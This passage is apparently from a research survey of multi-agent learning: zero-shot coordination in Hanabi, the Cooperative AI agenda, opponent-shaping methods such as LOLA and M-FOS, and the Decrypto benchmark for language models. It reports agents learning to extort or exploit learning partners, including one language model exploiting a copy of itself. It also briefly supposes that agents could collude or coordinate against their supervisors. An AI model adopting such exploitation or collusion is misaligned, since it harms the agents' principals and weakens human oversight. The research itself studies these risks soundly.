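| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
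| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Comparisons with the SAD row are rough because those agents had a different network design. The other-play agents here also did the extra prediction exercise. Level 1 scores nearly 21 points without any conventions, and almost as many with separately trained partners. Level 4 matches other-play in self-play, scores higher than it with separately trained partners, and scores about twice as much with the agent that imitates people.

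Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with one that relied on colour hints. Agents trained by other-play averaged only 4.05 points with this partner, but scored 22.81 with an agent that had also learned by other-play and hinted mostly with numbers. Agents trained to level 4 of off-belief learning scored 21.78 with the colour agent and 14.46 with the number agent. Good results with partners trained by the same method are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with partners trained by a different one.

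### Partners that play like people

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge tests agents by pairing them with human-like Hanabi partners. Dizdarević and colleagues trained four of these human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games, first to imitate people and then through further practice. The practice mattered because agents trained only to imitate played badly in situations they had not seen. In three-player games, these pure imitators scored zero about 71% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the finished proxies. The two-player proxies still chose the same move as a person 63% of the time, slightly less often than the pure imitators.

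The researchers released 3,079 human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, and kept the rest private. They limited the data on purpose, to encourage methods that can learn from a few examples of human play. Their first results, as average scores with the proxies, were:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Learning to partner an imitator of people | 19.41 | 11.89 |
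| Learning to partner a varied population | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation plus further practice | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Human proxies themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning came within two points of the proxies without using any human games. This is the best evidence that a method designed for zero-shot coordination also helps with people, or at least with good imitations of them. Human data also helps when there is enough of it. An agent that learned to partner an imitator trained on the entire private collection scored 22.59 with two players, more than off-belief learning. The language model, DeepSeek-R1, dates from early 2025, and its scores are a rough guide even to its own ability because it played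 only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other methods.

In this challenge, "human" refers narrowly to the players in the recorded games, who follow a shared written collection of strategies called the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues left tests with real people for later, though *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) had already reported such a test. When playing with strangers, its two AI agents outscored experts who had played more than 500 hours of Hanabi. The experts were clearly better when their partner was another expert, though each group played few games.

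### When the word "safe" appeared

Neither of the two founding papers contains a safety argument. In 2020 Hu and colleagues named cooperative games, communication and autonomous driving as uses for zero-shot coordination, and hoped to move deep reinforcement learning beyond games with a winner and a loser. In 2021 Hu and colleagues wanted AI systems that could coordinate with unfamiliar people and machines, and presented their scores as progress towards that. Foerster added assistive technologies to the list in his abstract for *Zero-Shot (Human-AI) Coordination (in Hanabi) and Ridge Rider*, a talk from before his move to Oxford.

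The danger was still easy to see in the examples of cars and swerving robots, where a misunderstanding can end in a crash. Some contributors also had links to the safety field. Treutlein did part of his work on the 2021 paper as an intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies AI safety. However, Foerster's warning in the LOLA paper was about agents with conflicting interests, and the early papers on zero-shot coordination do not repeat it.

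The word "safe" came later, in the University of Oxford governance initiative's profile of Foerster, which calls zero-shot coordination a crucial step towards *safe* human-AI coordination. St Anne's College, where he is a fellow, uses the engineering department's wording, which omits "safe". The governance profile also describes the lab's current aim as "safe and scalable" machine learning methods. An advertisement for research jobs at the Foerster Lab for AI Research, with contracts to the end of 2028, also emphasises "efficient and safe learning approaches", so the change of wording is more than one adjective added for readers interested in governance.

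The significance of the change is harder to judge. In reinforcement learning, "safe" often means only avoiding damaging actions during training and use, and it may mean no more than that in the advertisement. In *ERC Starter grant to fund development of foundational machine learning algorithms*, its announcement of Foerster's European grant, the University of Oxford promised agents that people would find easy to interpret but did not mention safety.

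The later research papers also mention safety only briefly. Dizdarević and colleagues mention it when they warn about rigid conventions, but their impact statement singles out no societal consequences. That statement is stock wording at machine learning conferences, so it is weak evidence of what they thought.

In 2026 Hayler and colleagues made a more specific comparison, likening a shared text of general coordination principles that they gave to language-model agents to the written "constitutions" that developers use to hold AI models to common safety standards. In a version of the game with the cat and the dog, the text led agents to remove the barrier for a guaranteed 5 points instead of gambling on a code. The comparison is about giving every agent the same written principles, and the benefit they measured was better coordination.

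The safety claim came after the main methods, which were in place by 2021, at least two years before the profile described them as a step towards safety. The researchers could adopt this description without changing their experiments because the danger of misunderstanding had always been part of the problem.

### Fewer accidents, but the same goals

The claim is reasonable if "safe" means fewer accidents between partners with the same goal. Suppose a nurse and a robot are lifting a patient together. They share the goal of not dropping the patient, so the main danger is that one misreads the other. A robot with a private code for "I'm about to let go" would be dangerous even though it shared the nurse's goal, and training it to act in ways a stranger can understand would reduce the danger. The closest evidence is the 2020 trial with people, in which teams lost all their lives about half as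 often with the other-play agent. Losing a life in Hanabi is a crude stand-in for an accident, but it usually results from a wrong belief about a card.

Even willing partners may understand the task differently. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), including Foerster, note that earlier work assumes every agent knows the exact task, knows that the others know it, and so on. They argue that this rarely holds in complex real settings, where tasks are hard to specify fully. If the nurse thinks the robot is moving the patient to a chair but it is heading for the bed, shared conventions about hand signals may not help.

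Every method described here gives all the agents the same reward, so none of them addresses an agent with bad goals. The agents also rely on that shared reward to interpret their partners' actions. You can infer that a hinted card is playable only because you know your partner wants to win. If you don't know what your partner wants, the same hint could be a mistake or an attempt to mislead you.

Off-belief learning at its lowest level offers some protection against hostile partners. A level-1 Bob ignores the light, so an Alice who wanted him to lose could not use it to fool him. Agents at higher levels coordinate best, but they assume that their partners make helpful moves and share useful facts, and a hostile partner could exploit that assumption. Hu and colleagues did not test the method with hostile partners, so this is an inference from how it works.

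Better coordination can also make a harmful agent more effective. An agent that helps commit fraud would benefit from working smoothly with unfamiliar software. If agents from different companies can coordinate without practice or prior agreement, they may also be able to coordinate against the people supervising them.

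## What did the Cooperative AI agenda ask for, and which Oxford work already fitted it?

The agents that learned zero-shot coordination all received the same reward, but AI agents that act for rival companies, or for a buyer and a seller, will have goals that partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field that would cover such cases. It defined Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

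Oxford's part in this agenda came from Allan Dafoe, not from its MARL groups. Dafoe worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects. He and his seven co-authors, all at DeepMind, thanked 25 people for their input, but not Foerster or Whiteson. But Edward Hughes, the second author, had helped Foerster and Whiteson write the paper on BAD, the Hanabi method that tracks what every player could know.

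### Four abilities

Dafoe and colleagues grouped what cooperation needs under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They explained these with a series of small games.

In the first, two researchers choose between projects C and D. One prefers C whatever the other does. The other only wants them to work on the same project. If the second researcher doesn't know the first's preference, they may end up on different projects. Understanding that preference is enough to prevent this.

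In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. Knowing this is not enough for them to coordinate, because either plan makes sense if both follow it, so they need to communicate. If one announces "stag" and the other believes it, both have good reason to hunt the stag.

Talk is less useful when interests conflict. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve, so a driver who hears "I'm going straight" may pretend not to have heard. If one driver could visibly lock the steering wheel, the other's only sensible choice would be to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player could solve the problem with a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does.

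Such promises usually need outside support from contracts, courts, reputation systems or social norms, which Dafoe and colleagues call institutions. They also apply the four abilities to self-driving cars. A car might need to recognise that a pedestrian looking at a phone hasn't seen it, warn the cars behind about debris, and promise not to take a parking space if another driver lets it pass. A city might need to work out the best congestion charge.

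### Serving one principal or several

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. Dafoe and colleagues call the problem of getting an agent to do what its principal wants "vertical". They call problems "horizontal" when they arise among two or more principals whose preferences all count.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to £320,000 for a house and the seller would accept £300,000. Each sends an AI assistant to negotiate. Both assistants hold out for a better price, exactly as their owners want, and the sale falls through. Both owners are worse off because the horizontal problem between the two assistants remains unsolved, even though there is no vertical failure between either assistant and its owner.

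AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, deals with the vertical problem. Dafoe and colleagues left alignment largely outside their field. They took agents' basic preferences as given and asked how the agents could do better together. They wrote that when alignment succeeds, a human and a machine have purely common interests, which is an extreme case among cooperation problems.

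They also listed safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness as established directions for making AI beneficial, and recommended adding cooperation to the list. In 2020, then, they presented Cooperative AI as separate from AI safety but complementary to it, since a society with many AI agents needs both loyal agents and ways for their principals to get along.

### A new name and a change of direction

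Dafoe and colleagues argued for the name "Cooperative AI" because it communicates the social goal of the research and reminds researchers what the work is for. Labels such as "multi-agent AI", "game theory" and "strategic interaction", they wrote, don't communicate that goal. This argument comes close to inviting researchers to describe existing work differently.

Besides giving existing work a common name, they wanted researchers from different fields to work on cooperation together, and they wanted machine learning to move away from games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. To show how much attention the field gave such games, they used keywords to sort multi-agent papers by the kind of game, a method they called a rough proxy. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, about 10% to 15% of citations of multi-agent work were to work on these games, compared with 2%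 in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

They wrote that multi-agent reinforcement learning already seemed to be "naturally reorienting" towards games of pure common interest, and gave Hanabi as their first example. They expected much of the research on cooperation to use such games, but said that work in mixed-motive settings would have to complement it, because problems of trust, deception and commitment arise there.

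They also warned that, without a precise scope, the new name might acquire an "amorphous cloud of meaning" and absorb neighbouring ideas such as aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. By this standard, a researcher could fairly call zero-shot coordination Cooperative AI, but would need a separate argument to call it alignment.

The agenda cannot have caused the interest in Hanabi, which it described as already growing. A turn to mixed-motive work after 2020 would be better evidence of its influence, but Foerster and Whiteson had begun such work in 2017.

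### What Oxford already had

Dafoe and colleagues cited at least six papers by Foerster and his co-authors. Some came mainly from Google or Facebook, so not all are strictly Oxford work.

| Work | Agents' interests | Where the agenda cites it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to communicate (2016) | Shared | Communication |
| LOLA (2017) | Partly conflicting | Communication, under teaching |
| Common knowledge in MARL (2018) | Shared | Understanding |
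| BAD (2018) | Shared | Communication |
| The Hanabi Challenge (2019) | Shared | Understanding and communication |
| Other-play (2020) | Shared | Communication |

The discussions of commitment and institutions cite two papers by Michael Wooldridge and others, from 2007 and 2009, on rules for groups of agents. Wooldridge later supervised Lewis Hammond at Oxford. The discussions cite no paper led by Foerster, so Oxford's MARL research covered about half of the agenda. Most of that research concerned agents with a common goal.

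LOLA was the exception. Dafoe and colleagues placed it under teaching because a good teacher considers what the student will learn when deciding how to act. LOLA lets one learning agent do something similar with another.

### How LOLA works

An ordinary or "naive" learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that determine the two players' policies, and let V¹(θ¹, θ²) be the total reward that player 1 can expect. A naive player 1 repeatedly takes the step

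θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²)

Here ∇₁V¹ is the gradient, the rate at which V¹ changes with each number in θ¹, and δ is the step size. The player takes a small step in the direction that raises its own reward fastest.

But player 2 is learning too, and will soon have moved to θ² + Δθ². Foerster and colleagues therefore had player 1 maximise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its reward after the partner's next lesson. They derived the new rule as follows:

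1. If the partner's step is small, the new reward is approximately V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²). The second part is the effect of the partner's step on player 1's reward.
2. Assume that the partner is a naive learner with step size η. Its step is then Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²). This depends on θ¹, because player 1's policy affects which changes are worthwhile for player 2.
3. Substitute this step into the first expression and find how the result changes with θ¹, treating ∇₂V¹ as fixed.

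This gives the LOLA rule:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The last term is new. Its first factor, ∇₂V¹, shows which changes in player 2's policy would help player 1. Its second, ∇₁∇₂V², shows how player 1 can affect what player 2 learns. Together they push player 1 towards policies that teach player 2 to act in player 1's favour.

A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows what this term does. The payoffs are again −1 each for two cooperators, −2 each for two defectors, and 0 for a lone defector whose partner gets −3. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q in a single round, player 1's expected payoff is −2 − p + 2q and player 2's is −2 − q + 2p. Cooperating lowers player 2's payoff by one point, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 therefore cannot change what player 2 learns, so the new term is zero and LOLA behaves like a naive learner.

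In a repeated game, player 1 can respond to what player 2 did. Suppose it cooperates with probability k if player 2 cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. Player 2 still cooperates with probability q each time. Leaving aside the first round, their average rewards are

V¹ = −2 + (2 − k)q

V² = −2 + (2k − 1)q

Say k is 0.2 and q is 0.5. Player 1 loses points now by returning favours, so V¹ falls by 0.5 for each unit of k, and a naive player 1 reduces k. LOLA adds η × (2 − k) × 2, which is 1.8 if η is 0.5. The total is +1.3, so a LOLA player increases k. Once k passes 0.5, player 2 scores higher by cooperating than by defecting, and starts learning to cooperate. If k reaches 1, player 1 copies player 2's last move, which is a famous strategy for the repeated game called tit-for-tat. Two players who cooperate throughout lose only 1 point each per round.

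In the actual experiment, each agent learned five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs. This accounts for the rise in average reward from −1.98 to −1.06.

These agents could calculate the gradients exactly. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the tit-for-tat figure fell to 66% and the average reward to −1.17, still far better than the naive pairs' results.

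Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Naive agents took coins regardless of colour. With LOLA, about 80% of the coins an agent picked up were its own colour. This fell to about 60% when agents had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour. That version is more realistic, since agents from rival companies are unlikely to show each other their internal settings.

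*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) appeared within a year of the agenda. Its experiments on simple repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma used a slightly modified version of LOLA's published code.

### Looking more than one step ahead

LOLA assumes its partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022), by a group that included Foerster, describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt.

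*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 points in a head-on crash. LOLA agents tended to drive straight so that the other driver would learn to swerve. Naive learners did swerve, but when two LOLA agents played each other, they lost an average of 86 points each.

Several fixes followed. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA tried to remove the false assumption about the partner, while POLA, the method from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), made the result independent of how an agent's parameters encode its policy.

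Lu and colleagues, all four of whom worked in Oxford's engineering department, took a different approach. Their method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole course of learning as a game in its own right. In the prisoner's dilemma it works like this:

1. The two agents play a complete repeated game with their current policies.
2. The partner updates its policy by its own learning method, which M-FOS does not need to know.
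3. M-FOS looks at the policies both agents have just used and picks its own policy for the next repeated game.
4. After 100 such games, M-FOS adjusts the way it picks policies, so as to earn more over the whole series.

M-FOS maximises its own total reward over the series of games, where the reward in each game depends on both players' policies. LOLA accounts only for the partner's next step, whereas M-FOS can trade a lower reward in game 5 for a higher one in game 50 by changing how the partner plays. M-FOS also needs no second derivatives, which are hard to estimate reliably.

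In the Coin Game, M-FOS works from its partner's past moves, without seeing the partner's policy. It averaged 44 points against an ordinary learner, which lost 25. Two M-FOS agents averaged about 21 each, compared with 4 for two ordinary learners.

SHAPER (2024), by Foerster and others, replaced M-FOS's two-level design with a single neural network that retains information from earlier games (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, 2025). *Leading the Pack* (2023) extended opponent shaping to games with more than two players.

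### Better totals, worse-off partners

The title of the LOLA paper refers to the other agent as an "opponent", and Foerster and colleagues described LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner. They expected that someone might find a way to exploit LOLA in turn. They had found no gain from a more elaborate version that anticipated a LOLA partner, but planned to try methods that search more widely.

Lu and colleagues found such a method. These are the average rewards per round when their agents learned the prisoner's dilemma together, with the totals added:

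| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 | −2.82 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 | −2.18 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −2.82 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2.02 |

LOLA took only mild advantage of its naive partner. It earned more than the partner, but the partner still did better than it would have with another naive learner. M-FOS left its naive partner worse off than another naive learner would have, even though the two players' combined payoff rose. It played tit-for-tat until the partner was cooperating, then alternated between imposing demanding terms and defecting outright. The partner could have averaged at least −2 by always defecting. It did worse because it changed its policy gradually, and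 M-FOS defected while the partner was still inclined to cooperate.

The demanding terms resemble zero-determinant extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. In the simplified game above, if player 1 sets k at 0.6, the rewards become V¹ = −2 + 1.4q and V² = −2 + 0.2q. Player 2 still gains by cooperating, so a learner that optimises only its own reward will move towards q = 1. At that point player 2 averages −1.8 and player 1 averages −0.6. Compared with mutual defection, player 1 gains seven times as much as player 2. M-FOS learned to play roughly this way against a partner that always gave the best possible response to its next policy.

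Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better result for each pairing, so its victory over LOLA is less secure than the table suggests. With a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants and keeps the best, M-FOS scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. With PPO, a standard method that improves by gradual steps, the scores were −1.03 and −1.02, close to full cooperation. This difference fits the suspicion in the 2017 paper that LOLA might be vulnerable to a wider search.

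When two M-FOS agents learned side by side, the results were unstable and depended on the agents' starting points. To get them to cooperate, the researchers first trained each agent mostly against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents.

### Shaping language models

LOLA is hard to apply to language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Language models have billions of these. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the idea of looking ahead to the partner's next update, but avoids the computationally heavy step of differentiating through the partner's learning rule.

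Garcia Segura and colleagues, at University College London, adapted M-FOS and SHAPER instead. They paired two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in repeated games where each move was a single letter. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. It could therefore learn how its behaviour affected its partner over several of the partner's updates.

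In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended up defecting against each other, which paid each of them 1 point. The shaper averaged 3.96 points against a naive learner, which averaged 0.10. In the Stag Hunt, the same method helped both players. Two naive learners averaged 1.30 points each because they mostly hunted hares, but when one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96.

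The games' payoffs explain the difference. In the Stag Hunt, the shaper earns most when its partner also does well, while in the prisoner's dilemma it earns most by defecting against a cooperator. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this by changing the shaper's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. Every run then ended in cooperation, and the naive partner earned 2.86.

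Rewarding the shaper for the two players' combined score did not work as well. The stable outcome was for the shaper to cooperate while its partner defected, because a shaper rewarded only for the total had no incentive to punish defection.

These experiments show that a language model can learn to exploit another model's learning without access to that model's internal settings. They used one small model and single-letter moves, so they don't show how shaping would work between stronger models that can talk, bargain and make threats.

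Piche and colleagues, based in Montreal, wanted models that would cooperate without being easy to exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning made their language models greedy in all three games they tried, while an existing model, GPT-OSS-120B, cooperated so readily that greedy agents could exploit it.

Advantage Alignment, a later relative of LOLA, trains an agent based on how well it has been doing recently and how much a given move would help its partner. Training encourages moves that help the partner when the agent has been doing well and discourages them when it has been doing badly. The resulting behavior resembles tit-for-tat, though no one has to write that strategy in by hand. The trained models earned more together than ordinary learners did, and they resisted exploitation by a greedy agent trained specifically against them. Training requires information about both agents' rewards,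 which competing companies might not want to share.

### Is opponent shaping cooperative?

Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation as a set of actions that benefits everyone involved. Compared with two naive learners playing each other, LOLA meets that standard with another LOLA agent and even with a naive learner. M-FOS meets it with another M-FOS agent but not with a naive learner.

Total reward can rise when one agent exploits another, so it is not enough to show that agents cooperated. When Gemma exploited its copy, the total roughly doubled, from 2 points to 4.06, while the copy lost nine-tenths of its reward.

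There is a good argument that the power to exploit can support cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks at Google on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The networks played half their games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. They weren't told whom they were facing, so they learned to work it out and adapt during the game.

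This adaptability made them vulnerable to extortion, which new agents learned when trained against them. But when the researchers paired two extortionists and continued training, each made the other more cooperative. In the full experiment, agents trained with the mixed set of partners learned to cooperate. Agents ended up in mutual defection if they trained only against each other, or if the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing.

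So agents that can pressure each other may end up cooperating because neither can safely take advantage of the other, but only if the two are roughly equal. An agent that plans across a hundred of its partner's updates has a large advantage over one that considers only its own next update, and commercial AI agents could easily differ that much. Dafoe and colleagues had warned that some cooperative skills could also be used for coercion.

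"Opponent shaping" is a more accurate name than "cooperative learning" because it doesn't imply that the opponent benefits. The research belongs within Cooperative AI because it studies the horizontal problem directly. Whether a shaper is cooperative depends on its goals and on how well its opponent can respond.

The agenda seems to have had little influence on the design of M-FOS. Lu and colleagues set out to fix the technical limits of LOLA and did not cite the agenda. The name "Cooperative AI" appears only in their acknowledgements, where they say the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored Schroeder de Witt. They called mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma a "catastrophic" outcome, but they were talking about a two-player game. For future work, they suggested using M-FOS to shape trading models and recommendation systems, without discussing who might be harmed.

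Three years later, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) used the M-FOS experiment, a result about learning in games, as a case study of how one AI agent could manipulate another. It describes the method and results much as the original paper did, including the switch from tit-for-tat to extortion and defection.

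## What changed when language models became the agents?

The M-FOS agents learned to play the prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs alone. For a language model, the game has usually appeared in its training data already, because pretraining, the first stage of its training, consists of predicting enormous amounts of human writing. The model has therefore learned about trust and revenge from that writing before the first round begins. An M-FOS agent could only cooperate or defect, but a language-model agent can also propose a deal, plead or lie.

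Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) asked in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* how much of the older research would still apply. They listed 18 unsolved problems and more than 200 research questions. Six of the 42 authors, including Foerster, Torr, Schroeder de Witt and Lewis Hammond, gave Oxford as an affiliation. The first and last authors were at Cambridge. The paper lists Foerster and Torr as advisers, so their authorship is weak evidence of what they were working on themselves.

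### Which assumptions failed

One of the 18 problems is that "multi-agent safety is not assured by single-agent safety". Careful tests of a single model may not show a developer how several copies will behave together. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues worried that agents built on the same model might fail in the same way at the same time, that groups might develop abilities no single agent has, and that agents might collude.

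They also doubted that results from MARL would carry over. Most of what the StarCraft benchmark took for granted is different for language models:

| | StarCraft agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No knowledge of the game | Pretraining on human writing |
| Goal | One reward function for the team | A prompt, plus tendencies left by training |
| Actions | Move, stop or attack a chosen enemy | Any text, and often the use of tools |
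| Conventions | Learned with teammates | Largely inherited from people |
| Training | One trainer for the whole team | Often separate companies, or one model in every role |

The change of goal matters most for the theory. In a Dec-POMDP, the reward r(s, **u**) defines the team's goal, and a researcher can calculate which policies serve it best. A language-model agent has no such function written down. Its developer can push it towards a goal with a prompt or further training, but pretraining also affects how it behaves, and Anwar, Saparov and colleagues note that this does not fit neatly into game theory. Language models also show many of the biases of the people who wrote their training text, so it is risky to predict their behaviour by assuming that they maximise anything. The usual MARL methods are also hard to use in practice, because they need a great many trials and scale badly to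 models of this size.

Agents that run on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each ask an assistant to check a lease, and both assistants run on the same model. If one misreads a clause, the other will probably misread it the same way, so neither will catch the mistake.

Other problems remained. Each agent still sees only part of the situation, since it has its own prompt and messages. It has to work with partners it has never met, and its principal's interests may conflict with theirs. A team has to work out which member was responsible for a shared success or failure. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues were encouraged by early evidence that some older mechanisms for cooperation would also help language models, but they wanted the others tested.

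Two of their research questions connect directly to the earlier Oxford work. In one, they asked for language-model versions of popular multi-agent benchmarks, such as Hanabi. In another, they asked how to adapt ideas from MARL, such as contracts and reputations. They also wondered whether an existing training method, apparently off-belief learning, could produce agents that cooperate while still using words in their ordinary sense. This would help against collusion, because agents that ignore private codes can't use them to conspire.

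In their guide for readers, they added that many of the problems were interesting in their own right and that people not mainly motivated by safety might find the list useful. A researcher could therefore work on a question from a safety agenda for purely scientific reasons.

### Decrypto

A year later, Foerster's group produced a benchmark for language models that was much like Hanabi. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted a commercial board game about secret messages. All three worked at both Meta and Oxford. Their paper fits the request for new benchmarks in *Foundational Challenges*, but they did not cite it, so the request may not have prompted their work.

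Alice and Bob form a team against an eavesdropper, Eve. The team shares four secret keywords in a fixed order, for example:

1. star
2. jazz
3. thunder
4. plane

Each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4. If the code is 2-3-4, she has to point Bob to jazz, thunder and plane, in that order, with three public hints. She might choose "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Bob and Eve guess the code separately, and then everyone learns the answer.

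Eve doesn't know the keywords, so on the first turn she can only guess at random. But she can see that "Zeus" went with digit 3. If "lightning" also goes with 3 on a later turn, she can work out that the third keyword relates to storms. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob can decode using the keywords but Eve can't decode using the earlier hints. Eve wins if she guesses two codes, or if Bob gets two wrong. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns.

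Lupu and colleagues wanted the game to be easy in every respect except reasoning about other players. It needs no arithmetic, maps or long documents. They class Hanabi, by contrast, as a game of symbolic reasoning. The game's 680 possible keywords give more than 8.8 billion sets of four, so a model can't get far by memorising games.

They also showed mathematically why Bob has to think about what Alice thinks about Eve. In their analysis, the probability that Bob should give to a code m after seeing the hints u is proportional to

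P_Lit(m | u)^(λβ) × (1 − P_Eve(m | u))^(λε)

The symbols have these meanings:

- P_Lit(m | u) is the probability that a listener who knows the keywords, and goes only by the literal meaning of the hints, would give to m.
- P_Eve(m | u) is the probability that Eve would guess m.
- β and ε, both between 0 and 1, measure how costly a misunderstanding and an interception would be on this turn.
- λ measures how reliably Alice picks good hints.

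Suppose the hints are "fusion, Zeus, pilot". "Fusion" could mean star, because stars run on nuclear fusion, or jazz, because jazz fusion is a kind of music. Taken literally, the codes 1-3-4 and 2-3-4 are equally likely. Suppose also that earlier hints have made jazz easy to recognise, so Eve would guess 2-3-4 with probability 0.6 and 1-3-4 with probability 0.1. If λ, β and ε are all 1, 1-3-4 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 2-3-4 gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Bob should then put the chance of 1-3-4 at 0.45 / 0.65, or about 69%, because Alice would probably have avoided such a revealing hint if she had meant jazz.

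If Eve has intercepted nothing before the eighth turn, one interception can no longer lose the game, so ε is 0 and Bob can go back to the literal meaning. The levels of off-belief learning build on literal meaning in a similar way.

### Strangers who have read the same books

Lupu and colleagues compared the language models with two simple programs based on older word lists, Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014). Each list gives every word a row of numbers, and words with related uses have similar numbers. A program playing Alice picks each hint at random from the K words closest to the keyword, and one playing Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword.

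Two programs communicate perfectly when they use the same word list, but often fail when their lists differ. In GloVe, "oil" is the 50th closest word to "fire", but in Word2Vec it is not among the closest 1,000. When K was above 128, most games between the two ended because Bob had misunderstood. The Hanabi agents failed in the same way, but with private codes instead of word lists.

The language models coordinated about as well with a different language model as with a copy of themselves, unlike the self-play agents in Hanabi. This is probably because the models learned their associations from much the same human writing. If so, pretraining supplies many of the shared conventions that weren't available to other-play and off-belief learning.

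This result calls for caution because the models played rather badly with every partner, which leaves less room for a gap, and because nobody had trained them on the game. Lupu and colleagues suggest training language models on Decrypto by self-play, or by other-play, to see whether private habits come back.

Larger models generally did better in every role, but most language-model teams rarely survived eight turns, because the models were much better at intercepting hints than at giving them. Badly worded prompts don't seem to explain this, since model size mattered much more than wording when the researchers tried 625 combinations of prompts on two of Meta's Llama models.

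### The comparison with people

To compare the models with people, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with a model in place of the human Bob, using the same hints and the same guesses from Eve. In a second set of replays, they kept both people and changed Eve. A game ends at Bob's second error, so 20 errors in ten games is the worst possible result:

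| Player | Errors as Bob, ten games | Games won as Bob | Average turns as Bob | Games the people won against it as Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (original games) | 11 | 40% | 6.90 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 6.57 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.23 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.53 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3% | 4.70 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 19.7 | 0% | 4.43 | 30% |
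| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 0% | 3.00 | 47% |
| GloVe | 20 | 0% | 3.10 | 20% |
| Word2Vec | 20 | 0% | 2.70 | 40% |

Only Claude came close to the human Bobs. The two word-list programs had beaten every language model when they played with each other, but lost every game with a human Alice. The distilled DeepSeek model had been the strongest language model in games among AI systems, but it also did poorly with people. As in Hanabi, a good score with one kind of partner did not predict a good score with another. Training on theory-of-mind puzzles didn't help either. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained this way lasted only 2.53 turns on average.

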